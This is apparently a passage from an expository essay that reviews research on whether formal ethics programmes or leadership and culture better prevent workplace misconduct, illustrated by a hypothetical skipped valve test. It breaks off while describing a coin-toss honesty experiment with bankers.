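# Formal and implicit ethics mechanisms as safeguards against misconduct, and whether the evidence applies to AI developers

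## Formal and implicit ethics mechanisms, and how misconduct is measured

Organisational ethics is the study of why people break laws or moral standards in their work and what their employers can do about it. Employers have two broad kinds of safeguard. A formal mechanism is one the organisation has written down, assigned to somebody or staffed, such as a code of ethics, a committee, a hotline or an audit. An implicit mechanism works through the example leaders set, the norms colleagues share and the conduct that earns rewards in practice. Some authors call formal mechanisms "explicit" and implicit ones "informal".

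Some researchers credit formal mechanisms such as codes, hotlines and audits with preventing misconduct, while others think implicit ones, such as leadership and culture, matter far more. Sceptics doubt that either achieves much unless regulators or courts enforce the rules. The dispute is now also relevant to companies that develop advanced AI, which have set up safety teams and review boards to oversee their own work.

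### A skipped test

Suppose a pressure valve company's procedures require a two-day burst test on every batch. On a Thursday, with a shipment due on Friday, the production manager tells an engineer to skip the test and sign the release form.

The company's formal mechanisms are a code that forbids releasing untested batches, an ombudsperson who will hear her in confidence, and a reporting line where she can complain anonymously. Her decision probably also depends on things the code doesn't show, such as what happened to a colleague who held back a batch last year. The plant director may have thanked him in front of the whole team. Or he may have missed a promotion afterward, which everyone took as a warning, and nobody has held back a batch since.

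Researchers were separating these two influences by the early 1990s. In *The institutionalization of organizational ethics*, Sims (1991) used a definition from an older management study by Purcell and Weber: "getting ethics formally and explicitly into daily business life", from board policy and a code down to routine decisions at every level. Sims himself stressed less tangible conditions: an ethically oriented culture, employees' commitment to the organisation, and the psychological contract, or the unwritten expectations that employer and employee have of each other. In *Ethics programs and their dimensions*, Brenner (1992) argued that every organisation has an ethics programme, with explicit and implicit parts. The valve company would have one even without a written code, because its managers teach staff what is acceptable whenever they reward or punish somebody.

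Later authors kept Brenner's distinction but narrowed his term "programme". Kaptein (2008), in *Ethics Programs and Ethical Cultures*, uses "programme" for the formal control system alone and "culture" for the informal one, which is now common usage. Marta, Singhapakdi and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptions about ethics institutionalization and quality of work life*, quote a definition of explicit ethics as "formally expressed without vagueness" and of implicit ethics as unspoken but understood by everyone to be crucial. They classify codes and training as explicit, and ethical leadership and open communication as implicit. Jose and Thibodeaux (1999), in *Institutionalization of Ethics*, made much the same distinction in their survey of American managers.

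### The parts of an ethics programme

One list of parts carries legal weight in the United States. Judges consult the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) when they sentence a convicted organisation, and an effective programme has a bearing on the penalty. The Commission asks at a minimum for:

- standards and procedures, with oversight by the board
- a named person in day-to-day charge who has direct access to the board
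- some care over whom the organisation puts in authority
- training
- monitoring and auditing
- a reporting system that staff can use without fear of retaliation
- incentives to comply, and discipline for those who do not
- a proper response once an offence comes to light.

Ethics committees and ombudspeople are missing from that list. Kaptein counts them among his nine components only as other names for the ethics officer or ethics office. But an officer typically investigates on management's behalf, a committee deliberates, and an ombudsperson keeps confidences. When a survey question groups them, nobody can tell from the answers which of them made a difference.

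The usual parts, and their intended use at the valve company, are these:

| Part | How it should prevent misconduct | The skipped test |
|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | Informs staff of the rule before they need it | The engineer can show her manager the rule against untested releases |
| Training | Informs, and gives practice in applying the code | She has rehearsed how to refuse such an order |
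| Ethics officer | Runs the programme, advises and investigates | She asks whether any exception exists |
| Ethics committee | Sets policy and judges hard cases | Its members decide who, if anyone, may waive the test |
| Ombudsperson | Advises in confidence, outside the chain of command | She talks through her options before anyone opens a case |
| Reporting line | Detects, and deters managers who count on silence | She reports the order without giving her name |
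| Monitoring and audit | Detects even when nobody speaks up | An auditor compares shipments with test records and finds the gap |
| Discipline | Deters | The manager expects to lose his post if the order comes out |
| Incentives | Make it worth while to comply | Her appraisal gives credit for completed tests as well as for units shipped |

A code or training mainly helps someone who did not know the rule or who wants support for following it. A reporting line works only if an employee is willing to use it. An audit can work even if everyone on the production floor keeps quiet, as long as the auditors look at the right records.

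Most of these parts are also useless to people who don't know they exist. Vrolijk and van der Vlist's *Institutionalisation of Ethics* compared the answers of 132 executives and 194 lower-level employees at the same 132 Dutch construction companies in 2008. Among the executives, 55% said their company had a code of conduct, compared with 36% of the employees. The figures for ethics training were 34% and 10%. Part of the gap may be uncertainty, because the researchers counted "unsure" as "does not exist". Still, an employee who is unsure whether a code exists will not cite it to her manager, and a study that relies on executives alone will probably overstate how much of a programme reaches lower-level employees.

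### The implicit side

Kaptein derived eight dimensions of ethical culture from 150 cases of misconduct that he could trace at least partly to workplace culture. Two of the dimensions concern the example leaders set, one for the board and middle management and one for direct supervisors. The split seems sensible, since an engineer follows the example of the production manager she sees every day and may never meet a director.

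Peers' norms come closest to what Kaptein calls supportability, the degree to which the organisation gets its people to identify with its ethical expectations. An engineer has a reason beyond any audit to refuse to sign off an untested batch if her colleagues would think less of her for signing, but refusing is awkward if they all sign. Rewards fall under sanctionability, the belief among staff that the organisation punishes bad conduct and rewards good conduct. Openness to dissent corresponds to discussability, the chance to raise a problem. An engineer who can say in a meeting that the batch is untested may resolve the matter without anyone needing a hotline. Kaptein also lists clarity about what the organisation expects, and transparency, which means that conduct and its consequences are visible to people who can act on them.

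His remaining dimension, feasibility, is whether people have the time, budget, equipment, information and authority to do their work properly. If a schedule allows one day for a two-day test, people will skip tests even under decent managers.

Ethical Systems' *Corporate Culture*, an online guide for businesses, gives a looser list of informal mechanisms, including role models and heroes, rituals, stories and language. These can contradict a company's official position. In a business-ethics manual, the US International Trade Administration contrasts newsletters and training with what experienced workers tell newcomers about "how things really work around here", and warns that people often turn cynical when the two accounts differ. In *When Formal Ethics Policies Differ From Informal Expectations*, Randi Sims (1998) found that among 107 managers, those who perceived a wider gap between formal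 and informal expectations had lower job satisfaction and commitment and stronger intentions to leave. The survey measured attitudes, so it cannot show that such a gap leads to misconduct.

In the extreme case, which researchers call decoupling, a programme exists on paper but managers ignore it in their daily decisions. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 amid accounting fraud, had a 64-page code of ethics with a memo from its chief executive. Brenner told PSU Magazine (2002) that people's real values come out under significant pressure.

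### Where the line blurs

A bonus scheme is formal because it is written down, but what staff learn from it depends on who actually gets paid. Suppose the valve company's scheme reserves a fifth of the bonus for complete test records, but for three years everyone who shipped on time has received the full bonus. The engineers will have learned to ignore the requirement for complete records.

Rewards appear on both of Kaptein's lists, with an incentive policy as a component of the programme and the belief that good conduct is rewarded as a dimension of culture. In a 2015 interview with Ethical Systems, the management scholar Linda Treviño put performance management among the formal systems. She also said that an ethical culture depends on aligning formal and informal systems, so on her view culture and formal programmes are not opposites. They can still be distinguished reasonably well by the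 evidence each requires. A researcher can check a company's files for an incentive policy, but has to ask employees whether they expect the company to honour it.

Kaptein guarded against the overlap in his survey of 4,056 working Americans by keeping all mention of the ethics programme out of the questions on culture. A harder problem is that managers often introduce a programme to improve the culture, and Marta and colleagues doubt that an organisation is likely to have implicit ethics without explicit forms. If a code reduces misconduct by changing the culture, a statistical comparison that holds culture constant will show little or no effect of the code.

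### What counts as misconduct, and four ways to measure it

Misconduct can be a crime, a breach of the organisation's own rules, or conduct that is lawful and permitted but wrong by wider moral standards. The Sentencing Commission defines a compliance and ethics programme as one designed to prevent and detect criminal conduct. Shipping untested valves may not break any statute, depending on the country and the product, but it does break the company's procedures.

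Surveys of misconduct can also miss conduct that harms people outside the organisation. *Developing a measure of unethical behavior in the Workplace* (Kaptein, 2008) found only one empirically tested survey measure of observed misconduct, and it dealt mainly with cheating inside the organisation. Such a survey would pick up an employee who pads an expense claim, but it might miss an engineer who signs off untested valves because her manager wants them shipped. Kaptein's new measure has 37 items, grouped largely by the party concerned, such as financiers.

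The most common measure from surveys of this type is observed misconduct, meaning how often employees say they have seen others do something wrong. Researchers use it because people will report things about colleagues that they would not admit about themselves. But it misses misconduct that nobody sees, and it may count one act several times if several people witness it. *Painting with the Same Brush?* (Zuber and Kaptein, 2014) tested the measure on the Swiss working population by asking for both observer reports and self-reports. The ratio of observer reports to self-reports ranged from 1.46, for improperly gathering a competitor's confidential information, to 6.4, for harassment or a hostile work environment. Two offences that employees admit to equally often could therefore differ more than fourfold in observer reports. Neither kind of report gives the true rate. Comparing the same offence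 across companies is safer than comparing different offences, but an open-plan workplace may still produce more witnesses than one with closed offices.

Other researchers measure stated intentions by giving people a vignette, a short written scene, and asking what they would do. Researchers can change one detail, such as whether the manager's own boss knows about the order, and assign the versions at random to isolate that detail's effect. But refusing on a questionnaire doesn't put a respondent's bonus at risk. Some respondents give the answer that looks good, and sincere ones can misjudge how they would behave.

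Experiments on cheating avoid that weakness. In a common design, participants roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number. Honest reports of a fair die average 3.5. If several hundred people report an average of 4.2, some of them almost certainly lied, though the experimenter cannot tell which. The cheating is real, but the sums are usually small and the participants have no career at stake. Those who cheat also mostly do so alone and for themselves, whereas the valve case involves an order from a superior.

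Official violations and lawsuits concern real organisations and often serious harm, but they cover only what inspectors or plaintiffs discovered and chose to pursue. An agency that doubles its inspections will probably find more violations in companies that have not changed. Years can also pass between an offence and a judgment. A single case is weak evidence about an ethics programme. The U.S. Sentencing Commission accepts that failure to prevent one offence does not necessarily make a programme ineffective, although it treats repeated similar misconduct as grounds for doubt.

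### Why report counts mislead

Many organisations also count the complaints made through their own reporting line. This count is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that staff report, and both can change at once, so a rise in complaints does not necessarily mean that misconduct has increased.

The valve company can serve as an example again, with invented figures. In one year it has 100 incidents, and staff report 20% of them. The company then replaces the production manager and starts to protect people who complain. The next year it has 60 incidents, staff report 50% of them, and the board sees 30 reports. Misconduct has fallen by 40%, but reports have risen by 50%. With 60 incidents, the board would see more reports than in the first year whenever staff reported more than a third of them.

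The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If managers instead punish people who complain, incidents might rise to 150 while the share reported falls to 10%. The board would then see 15 reports and might wrongly conclude that conduct had improved.

Some evidence suggests that the share of misconduct that gets reported changes with the amount of misconduct. *How Much You See Is How You Respond* (Kaptein, 2020) surveyed 3,076 employees in the United States and found that the more misconduct they observed, the less they intended to report it internally, though this decline flattened out at higher frequencies. Their intention to report it outside the organisation rose steadily. The relationship also varied with how supportive they believed management would be towards people who report. The survey measured stated intentions, which may not match behaviour. If actual reporting follows the same pattern,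 internal counts will understate the difference between an organisation with little misconduct and one with a lot.

To interpret its count of reports, an organisation therefore needs a separate estimate of the share of incidents that staff report. An anonymous survey can provide a rough estimate if it asks staff what they saw and whether they reported it. The valve company could then divide 20 reports by 20% and 30 reports by 50%, and find that incidents fell from 100 to 60.

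## The case for formal ethics programmes

Supporters of formal programmes attribute misconduct at work to three problems. Some employees don't know the rule, others know it but expect to get away with breaking it, and others would like to object but have nobody safe to tell. A full ethics programme tries to deal with all three.

The argument that audits and discipline deter misconduct comes from economics. Someone who weighs gains against penalties will break a rule if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose the valve company's production manager earns a $5,000 bonus by shipping on Friday, and losing his job would cost him $80,000. If he puts the chance of detection at 5%, the expected penalty is $4,000, so he gains by skipping the test. An auditor who compares shipments with test records might raise that chance to 20%, and the expected penalty to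 $16,000. Harsher punishment is a poor substitute for detection. If the chance of detection were only 1%, the penalty would have to exceed $500,000 to outweigh the bonus.

Few people decide whether to break a rule by cold calculation, and a written rule may also work on those who want to think of themselves as honest. People often excuse small wrongs by calling them something else. A $50 limit on gifts leaves far less room for this than a ban on "excessive" gifts. Likewise, an instruction to "run a two-day burst test on every batch" is harder to reinterpret than one to "test adequately".

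Supporters also argue that formal programmes can outlast individual leaders. If the valve company's safe conduct depends on a plant director who thanks people for holding back bad batches, it may end when he retires. A code, an auditor's budget and an ethics officer's access to the board stay in place until somebody removes them, and removing them leaves a record. A new director could still ignore them without abolishing them, so the argument shows only that written arrangements are harder to lose than informal ones.

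Most supporters see formal programmes as compatible with company culture. *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024), a report by ECI, an American organisation that promotes ethics programmes, presents them as a way to build a company's values into both its policies and its culture, with the support of executives.

### How American sentencing rules spread programmes

Ethics programmes became standard in large American companies after November 1991, when the U.S. Sentencing Commission's guidelines for organisations took effect. American law can hold a company criminally liable for a crime an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Even well-intentioned directors therefore have to consider that their company could be convicted.

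The guidelines reduce the fine for an organisation that already has an effective ethics programme when the offence occurs. A judge starts from a base amount that reflects the seriousness of the offence, then multiplies it according to a culpability score. The score starts at five points, which gives a range of one to two times the base amount. An effective programme takes off three points, which lowers the range to 0.4–0.8 times. For a base amount of $10 million, the organisation would face a fine of $4–8 million instead of $10–20 million. It loses the reduction if it unreasonably delays reporting the offence to the authorities. A convicted organisation with 50 or more employees and no effective programme also goes on probation.

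The Commission's list of minimum requirements gave companies a template. Ethics Research Center's *The State of Ethics in Large Companies* (2015) also defines a programme by six elements from the same chapter of the guidelines. The IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, now has a guide to checking such programmes. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Ethics Programs* (2026) covers reporting systems, investigations, training, accountability and protection for people who raise concerns.

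The guidelines were not the only reason companies adopted codes. Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, also mentions stakeholder pressure and legal obligations. The paper cites a KPMG count in which 87% of the Fortune Global 200, a list of the world's largest companies, had a code. Many of those companies are based outside the United States.

A lower fine gives companies a reason to have a programme, but it may also tempt some to adopt one mainly for show. Stucke's *In Search of Effective Ethics & Compliance Programs* argues that corporate crime and ineffective compliance have persisted despite the incentive. According to Ethical Systems' *Compliance & Ethics Programs*, he faults the guidelines for assuming that people will be ethical only when it benefits them. Persistent crime does not by itself show that programmes fail, since nobody knows how much there would have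 been without them. Researchers have to compare people or organisations that differ in their programmes to find out.

### Nine components and observed misconduct

Kaptein's 2015 study made the broadest comparison, using a survey that asked 5,065 employees of American companies about nine components of an ethics programme and the misconduct they had observed. Employees saw less misconduct in organisations that had a programme, and the more components an organisation had, the less misconduct they saw.

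He then worked out which components mattered and in what order a company should introduce them:

| Recommended order | Component | Link with less observed misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code of ethics | Direct |
| 2 | Training and communication | Direct |
| 3 | Accountability policies | Direct, and the strongest of all |
| 4 | Monitoring and auditing | Direct |
| 5 | Investigation and correction policies | Direct |
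| 6 | Ethics officer or office | Indirect |
| 7 | Reporting line | Indirect |
| 8 | Incentive policies | Indirect |
| No place | Pre-employment screening | None found |

Accountability policies set out how the organisation holds people responsible for what they do. Their strong results fit the deterrence argument, because a code that nobody enforces doesn't change the expected penalty. The code still comes first in Kaptein's order because it supplies the content that the other components teach and enforce. An auditor at the valve company needs a rule about burst tests before she can find a breach of it.

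Screening is the exception, although the Sentencing Commission's minimum requirements include something similar. Background checks may not predict conduct that depends on deadlines and managers, or employees may know too little about how their employer screens applicants to answer the question well.

The recommended order calls for some caution because Kaptein found that, apart from screening, it closely matches the order in which American organisations already adopt the components. If most companies with a reporting line already have a code, training and audits, a survey will include few cases that show what a reporting line does without them. The "indirect" links in the lower half of the table may partly reflect this overlap. To test the order, a company would have to introduce the components one at a time and measure misconduct after each.

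The survey also relies on employees to report both the ethics programmes and the conduct at their workplace. Someone who likes her employer may remember the ethics training and overlook padded expense claims, while a resentful colleague may forget the training and notice the claims. Their answers would produce a link between programmes and good conduct even if both worked under identical conditions.

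Much of the research on ethics programmes comes from Kaptein. His profile at the Rotterdam School of Management lists him as an equity partner at KPMG, where he helps organisations with ethics and compliance. This makes evidence from other researchers more valuable, though it is no reason to dismiss his data.

### Why studies of codes disagree

Researchers have studied codes of ethics more than any other component, but the results are inconsistent. Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed 79 empirical studies in 2008. Of these, 35% found codes effective, 16% found a weak relationship, 33% found no significant relationship and 14% had mixed results. One study found that a code could be counterproductive.

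Such a tally gives little information about the size of a code's effect. A small study can easily miss a modest effect and then count as a "no" even though its data are compatible with a useful reduction in misconduct. One of the negative studies surveyed just 86 MBA students. Studies that find an effect may also be easier to publish, which would bias the tally in favour of codes.

The studies also measured different things. Some measured whether respondents found questionable practices acceptable, others measured what respondents said they would do in a hypothetical situation, and relatively few measured misconduct in real workplaces. A code could easily change what people say about bribery without changing who pays bribes. Kaptein found conflicting results even among studies closer to actual conduct. Adams, Tashchian and Shore (2001) surveyed 766 working Americans and concluded that codes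 reduce violations. Farrell, Cobbin and Farrell (2002) surveyed 545 employees and 25 managers at eight companies and concluded that codes are ineffective. McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002) found that codes did not reduce violations of health and safety rules.

Kaptein's explanation is that most researchers asked only whether a code existed. They therefore counted a booklet that new staff sign on their first day and never see again the same as one that managers discuss every month. In an experiment, Laczniak and Inderrieden (1987) had MBA students work through a manager's in-tray, and the results suggested that codes have an effect only when backed by sanctions. Kohut and Corriher thought the codes in their survey of 86 students had failed because companies had hardly communicated them.

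Kaptein tested this explanation by adding five factors to the existence of a code: its content, how often and how well the company communicates about it, and how far senior and local managers each build it into daily work. The full model accounted for 30.4% of the variation in unethical behaviour, and the existence of a code on its own accounted for very little.

This result only partly supports formal programmes. Training sessions and clear wording are formal mechanisms, but two of the five factors depend on what managers do, so an advocate of ethical leadership could also cite it.

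### Whether better companies simply adopt more

The main objection to all these comparisons is that companies with programmes differ in other ways from companies without them. Directors who care about conduct will probably pay for an ethics programme and also promote decent managers. Their company might have less misconduct than its competitors even if the programme had no effect.

The bias can also make formal programmes look less effective than they are. A company that has just paid a large fine may adopt every component on Kaptein's list within a year. A survey soon afterwards would show a complete programme alongside a bad record, which might make the programme look useless or even harmful.

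Researchers can adjust for company size and industry, but it is much harder to measure how much directors cared about ethics before they adopted a programme. Kaptein's 2015 survey therefore cannot show whether programmes reduce misconduct, and neither can the many studies of ethics codes that compare companies. To find out, researchers need to compare people who work under the same conditions but differ in the code or training they received, for reasons unrelated to their honesty.

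### A randomised test of a code

One group of researchers met this requirement with an experiment at a single European multinational. In early 2015 they invited 4,659 of its managers to take part, and 1,005 did. A computer assigned each manager at random to one of eleven groups. Ten groups read a one-page code for a fictitious company and completed a short exercise on it, while the eleventh did neither.

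All ten codes contained the same rules, and each had one distinguishing feature. One had pictures of correct behaviour, for example, and another had a foreword threatening sanctions. Two left very little room for discretion, and two others described a channel for reporting misconduct.

The managers then read six short scenarios that the company's compliance officers had helped to write. Four were about their own conduct, such as whether they would charge the company for a double hotel room after bringing a spouse on a business trip. The other two were about whether they would report someone else, in one case a line manager who had demanded a kickback from a supplier.

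Managers without a code scored an average of 7.6 for unethical intentions on a scale from 4 to 24, while those with any of the codes averaged 6.6. The difference is statistically significant but modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations, and having a code accounted for less than 1% of the variation in answers. Having a code also raised managers' willingness to report misconduct from 9.2 to 9.8 on a scale from 2 to 12.

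The researchers concluded that a code's design matters more than its existence. Pictures of correct behaviour, a foreword stressing the company's values and an unsigned text with strict limits were each more effective than having no code, even after they adjusted for the managers' backgrounds. Worked examples, pictures of bad behaviour and a threatening foreword were not.

The figures don't support so strong a conclusion. All ten codes had better average scores than no code, ranging from 6.1 for the best to 7.1 for the worst. But each group had only about 90 managers, and their answers varied widely, so ten identical codes would typically produce a gap of about one point between the best and worst groups by chance. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that reading a code improves people's intentions, but it was probably too small to show which design works best.

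The evidence on training is weaker because the researchers did not assign it at random but asked managers which of the company's own courses they had attended. Managers who had attended more sessions, or sessions on specific subjects such as corruption, were more willing to report misconduct by others. Their intentions about their own conduct were no better once the researchers accounted for factors such as region and seniority. Training may make people more alert to other people's behaviour than to their own. The company may also send different kinds of managers on different courses.

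Differences between companies can't explain the result, because the managers all worked for the same company and were randomly assigned. But the experiment measured only stated intentions, and the managers had read the code minutes before answering. An engineer under pressure at work may have read her company's code months earlier.

### The investment advisers' exam

Evidence about actual misconduct comes from a change to a US licensing exam. According to MIT Sloan, many investment advisers have to pass the Series 66, which the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA) designs and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority administers. The exam's section on rules and ethics deals largely with an adviser's duty to put the investor's interests first.

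Until the end of 2009, rules and ethics made up about 80% of the Series 66 exam. From January 2010 they made up about half, and the rest was technical material. The new syllabus, NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011), covers financial ratios, rates of return and types of investment risk. Candidates who took the exam a few months apart, on either side of the change, therefore had to study quite different amounts of ethics.

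Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, used this change to compare advisers who worked for the same employer, in the same place and in the same year. Those who had passed the older exam, which covered more rules and ethics, were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct than those who had passed the newer one. Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019) reports that the study covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and financial representatives. Kowaleski told the magazine that such evidence had been missing because researchers could rarely observe both the training people received and their later behaviour.

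The comparison answers the main objection well. Two advisers in the same office share an employer, an ethics programme and probably a manager, so a better-run company cannot explain the difference between them. Individual employers also did not choose the exam's content. However, advisers who passed the older exam generally entered the profession earlier. The researchers considered whether the change in the exam had altered who entered the profession, and concluded that this did not fully explain the difference.

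They also concluded that the exam changed what advisers regarded as acceptable, as well as teaching them particular rules. Sutherland told MIT Sloan that ethics training can make people value their reputation more and feel worse about misconduct. If so, a formal requirement can work by changing attitudes as well as by informing people.

Kowaleski and colleagues also found that advisers who had passed the exam with more ethics content were more likely to leave employers during a scandal, and that such departures predicted future scandals. This is good for the clients who follow them, but the employer may lose the people most likely to object. A board could treat a run of resignations as a warning even when its reporting line receives few reports.

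The result applies most directly to training that people must pass to keep working in their field. A candidate who fails the Series 66 doesn't get the qualification, whereas an employee can often click through an annual ethics course in half an hour. Evidence on annual courses like this is harder to find. According to *Outcomes of Ethics Training Programs in the Workplace* (2026), earlier reviews of ethics training concentrated on academic education. The exam result also doesn't show whether an ethics committee or a reporting line would have had a similar effect.

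### Programmes inside a single company

Researchers can also compare teams within one company instead of comparing companies. Cabana and Kaptein (2025), in *Team ethical culture as a coupling mechanism*, surveyed 202 teams at a business organisation in the United Kingdom to learn why a programme that a company has put into practice sometimes still fails to prevent misconduct. They call this failure means–ends decoupling, as distinct from the more familiar case of a programme that exists only on paper.

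Their results suggest that a well-implemented programme reduces unethical behaviour through the ethical culture of each team. At the valve company, the same training might lead one team to stop signing off untested batches while another kept doing so because its members still expected trouble for missing a shipment.

The design rules out differences between companies as an explanation for the result, but not differences between teams. A good supervisor may both implement the programme properly and create a healthy culture, in which case some of the effect attributed to the programme would be due to the supervisor. Unlike the exam study, the survey could not draw on an outside change that altered the programme for some people while their managers stayed the same.

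## The case for leadership and culture

Cabana and Kaptein's survey suggests that an ethics programme works only through the culture of each team. If so, employers may do better to work on the culture itself. People who favour implicit mechanisms think that staff learn what an organisation really wants by watching whom its leaders promote, excuse and punish, and that they ignore the code when those decisions contradict it.

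The argument is that employees learn more about a manager's priorities from what he does than from what he says. A plant director can announce that safety comes before deadlines without giving anything up, so engineers learn little from it about what he will do when the two conflict. Holding back a shipment for safety costs money and annoys a customer, so everyone who hears about it has better evidence of his priorities. Killingsworth (2012) argued in *Modeling the Message* that companies should therefore treat managers' behaviour as a form of communication about compliance, because it contains messages "which employees internalize and act upon".

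Leaders' decisions also affect deterrence. With a 20% chance of detection, the production manager's expected penalty of $16,000 exceeded his $5,000 bonus, but that figure assumed the company dismisses everyone it catches. If he has seen it dismiss one such manager in five and let the others off with a warning, the expected penalty drops to $3,200 under the same written policy, and skipping the test pays again.

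Nobody can write a rule for every situation. An engineer may run into a problem that her company's code of conduct doesn't cover, such as a new sensor that gives odd readings during a burst test. She then has to guess what her employer would want, and her best guide is how it has treated similar cases.

### What managers and employees think works

In a mail survey by Jose and Thibodeaux, 86 corporate-level marketing and human-resource managers at American multinationals rated implicit forms of ethics, such as leadership, corporate culture and support from top management, as more effective than explicit forms such as ethics officers, committees and newsletters. The managers thought ethics was good for profits but saw no need for more formal arrangements.

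The survey collected opinions and did not measure misconduct, so it cannot show whether companies with good leaders had less of it than companies with active committees. Managers may also favour leadership because they provide it. A manager who deals with her boss every day may know very little about an ethics committee that hears cases in private.

Treviño and colleagues (1999), in *Managing ethics and legal compliance*, surveyed employees at six large American companies and found that a cultural approach based on values worked best. The critical elements were leaders' commitment to ethics, fair treatment of employees, rewards for ethical conduct, concern for people outside the company, and consistency between policies and actions. The benefits of managing ethics well included less unethical and illegal behaviour, and employees who were more willing to bring their managers bad news.

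Fair treatment belongs on that list even though it has little to do with codes or compliance. Employees who think their company cheats them over pay or promotions have little reason to believe what it says about integrity, and some may feel entitled to take something back.

Treviño and colleagues found that the most damaging factors were a culture of unquestioning obedience and self-interest, and a belief among employees that the ethics programme existed only to protect top management from blame. For example, an engineer might sign a form every year to confirm that she has read the ethics code. If she expects the company to use that form after an accident to blame her instead of the manager who gave the order, she probably won't take her doubts to the ethics office.

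The belief could also result from misconduct. Staff who have watched senior managers escape punishment will naturally conclude that the programme exists to protect those managers, and a single survey cannot show which came first. Still, the finding is a warning to companies that adopt a programme mainly to reduce a possible fine. Van Rooij and Fine (2018), in *Toxic Corporate Culture*, similarly advise companies to stop concentrating on blame and punishment and promote transparency and honesty.

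None of this justifies doing without a formal programme. *Compliance and values oriented ethics programs* reports a survey at a large financial services company that had one. Employees who thought the programme was meant to affirm ethical values gave better answers on seven outcomes, and those who thought it was meant to secure compliance gave better answers on four. The survey compared two ways of running a formal programme, and both appeared to have some benefit.

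### Which parts of a culture matter

*Understanding unethical behavior by unraveling ethical culture* (Kaptein, 2011) tested Kaptein's eight dimensions of ethical culture using data from 341 groups, each consisting of a manager and two direct reports. Six dimensions were associated with less observed misconduct: the examples set by management and by supervisors, feasibility, supportability, discussability and sanctionability. The other two, clarity and transparency, had no significant link to it.

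The result for clarity is a problem for the view that codes should come first, because a code's main purpose is to make clear what the organisation expects. Perhaps most employees already know that they should not falsify records, in which case a clearer rule would change little. But managers who set a good example probably also explain the rules, so clarity likely overlaps with other dimensions, which makes its separate contribution hard to detect. The lack of a significant link therefore does not prove that clarity contributes nothing.

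The study may have understated the effect of transparency because it measured observed misconduct. Where conduct is easy to see, people might behave better, but their colleagues might also notice more of the misconduct that remains, so the amount observed could stay the same.

The outcome measure was also very broad, since Kaptein's scale runs from doing business with disreputable suppliers to violating international labour or human rights. A link between culture and the total score does not show that a good culture prevents the most serious offences, which few employees witness.

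Mayer, Kuenzi and colleagues (2009) surveyed 904 employees and 195 managers in 195 departments to study how senior leaders' example reaches the rest of the staff. Departments with more ethical leadership, from either top managers or supervisors, had less deviant behaviour. Top managers influenced employees through the supervisors, which the researchers call a trickle-down effect. If they are right, a chief executive's speech about integrity will do little at the valve company unless the production manager starts to act differently.

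Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013) argued that an ethical supervisor's effect on internal reporting depends on how co-workers behave. They suggested that supervisors and co-workers together influence how much an employee fears retaliation and whether she thinks a report would be futile. An engineer might trust her supervisor completely and still keep quiet if she expects her team to shun her.

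### The trouble with asking people about their boss

Most of this evidence comes from surveys, and people who like their boss tend to rate everything about their workplace more highly. Surveys of formal programmes have a similar weakness, but it is worse for leadership because a researcher can check whether a company has a reporting line, whereas an employee's statement that her supervisor sets a good example is an opinion.

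Researchers can reduce bias by asking some employees about the leader and others about misconduct. Averaging answers within a department also helps, because individual friendships and grudges partly cancel out, but a charming supervisor could still improve everyone's answers. Kish-Gephart and colleagues combined many surveys in a meta-analysis of unethical choices at work. This method reduces chance error but doesn't remove any bias that the surveys share.

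Cause and effect may also run the other way. After a scandal, people in a department will probably think less of their leaders, even if the leaders had no part in it.

Researchers can get around these problems by taking the record of misconduct from a source other than employees. *Under Pressure* uses the legal and regulatory violations of 925 publicly traded American firms. It measures each firm's culture by applying language-processing software to employee reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. Firms with more performance pressure paid more in fines. The link was stronger in decentralised firms, and the results partly supported the idea that it is weaker in firms with more formal structures.

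Fines are a better measure of misconduct than survey answers because they do not depend on whether employees like their boss. But the people who post reviews may not be typical employees, and those who post after a scandal may focus on workplace pressure because the press has just blamed it. Fines also depend on which firms regulators choose to pursue.

### Advertised values and perceived ones

Supporters of culture often claim that a company's stated values have little to do with how its managers behave. In *The value of corporate culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) compared companies' proclaimed values with employees' opinions of their managers. Their data came from the Great Place to Work Institute, which surveys employees at more than 1,000 American firms (Chicago Booth Review, 2014). They measured integrity by whether employees thought that "management's actions match their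 words" and that management was honest and ethical in its business practices (CU Times, 2015).

Guiso and colleagues found that a firm's proclaimed values appeared irrelevant to its performance, but that firms did better when employees saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical. In an early version of their paper, they also reported that advertised values did not correlate with the values employees shared, or even with those of the firm's own managers. A job applicant who reads about integrity on a company's website therefore learns almost nothing about whether its staff trust top managers.

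This is stronger evidence against slogans than against codes. Nobody can discipline a manager for breaching "integrity" on a website, which is much vaguer than a rule that requires a two-day burst test. Traditional measures of corporate governance also had little effect on integrity, but they don't measure ethics programmes.

A bigger limitation is that Guiso and colleagues measured performance, including financial results and customer satisfaction, not misconduct. A company can make money for years while cheating its customers. Klein (2013), in *Guiso, Sapienza, and Zingales on Corporate Culture*, also pointed out that the data are cross-sectional, so they cannot show whether a strong culture causes strong performance or the reverse. Employees at a thriving company may think well of their managers because the bonuses are good. Guiso and colleagues tried to correct for this halo effect, but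 such corrections are rarely complete.

### Bankers tossing coins

Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect, though usually with small stakes. *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) tested whether the culture of banking makes people dishonest. The researchers recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and randomly divided them into two groups. They did this because banking might attract less honest applicants, so comparing bankers with other people would not have isolated the effect of the culture.

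One group answered seven questions about their work, such as their role at the bank. The other answered questions on unrelated subjects, such as how much television they watched. The researchers reasoned that people who have just been thinking about their job are more likely to follow its norms, so the first group should cheat more if those norms favour dishonesty.

Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, so a participant could claim up to $200. To imitate competition in banking, the researchers paid only those who claimed at least as much as a randomly chosen person from a pilot study.

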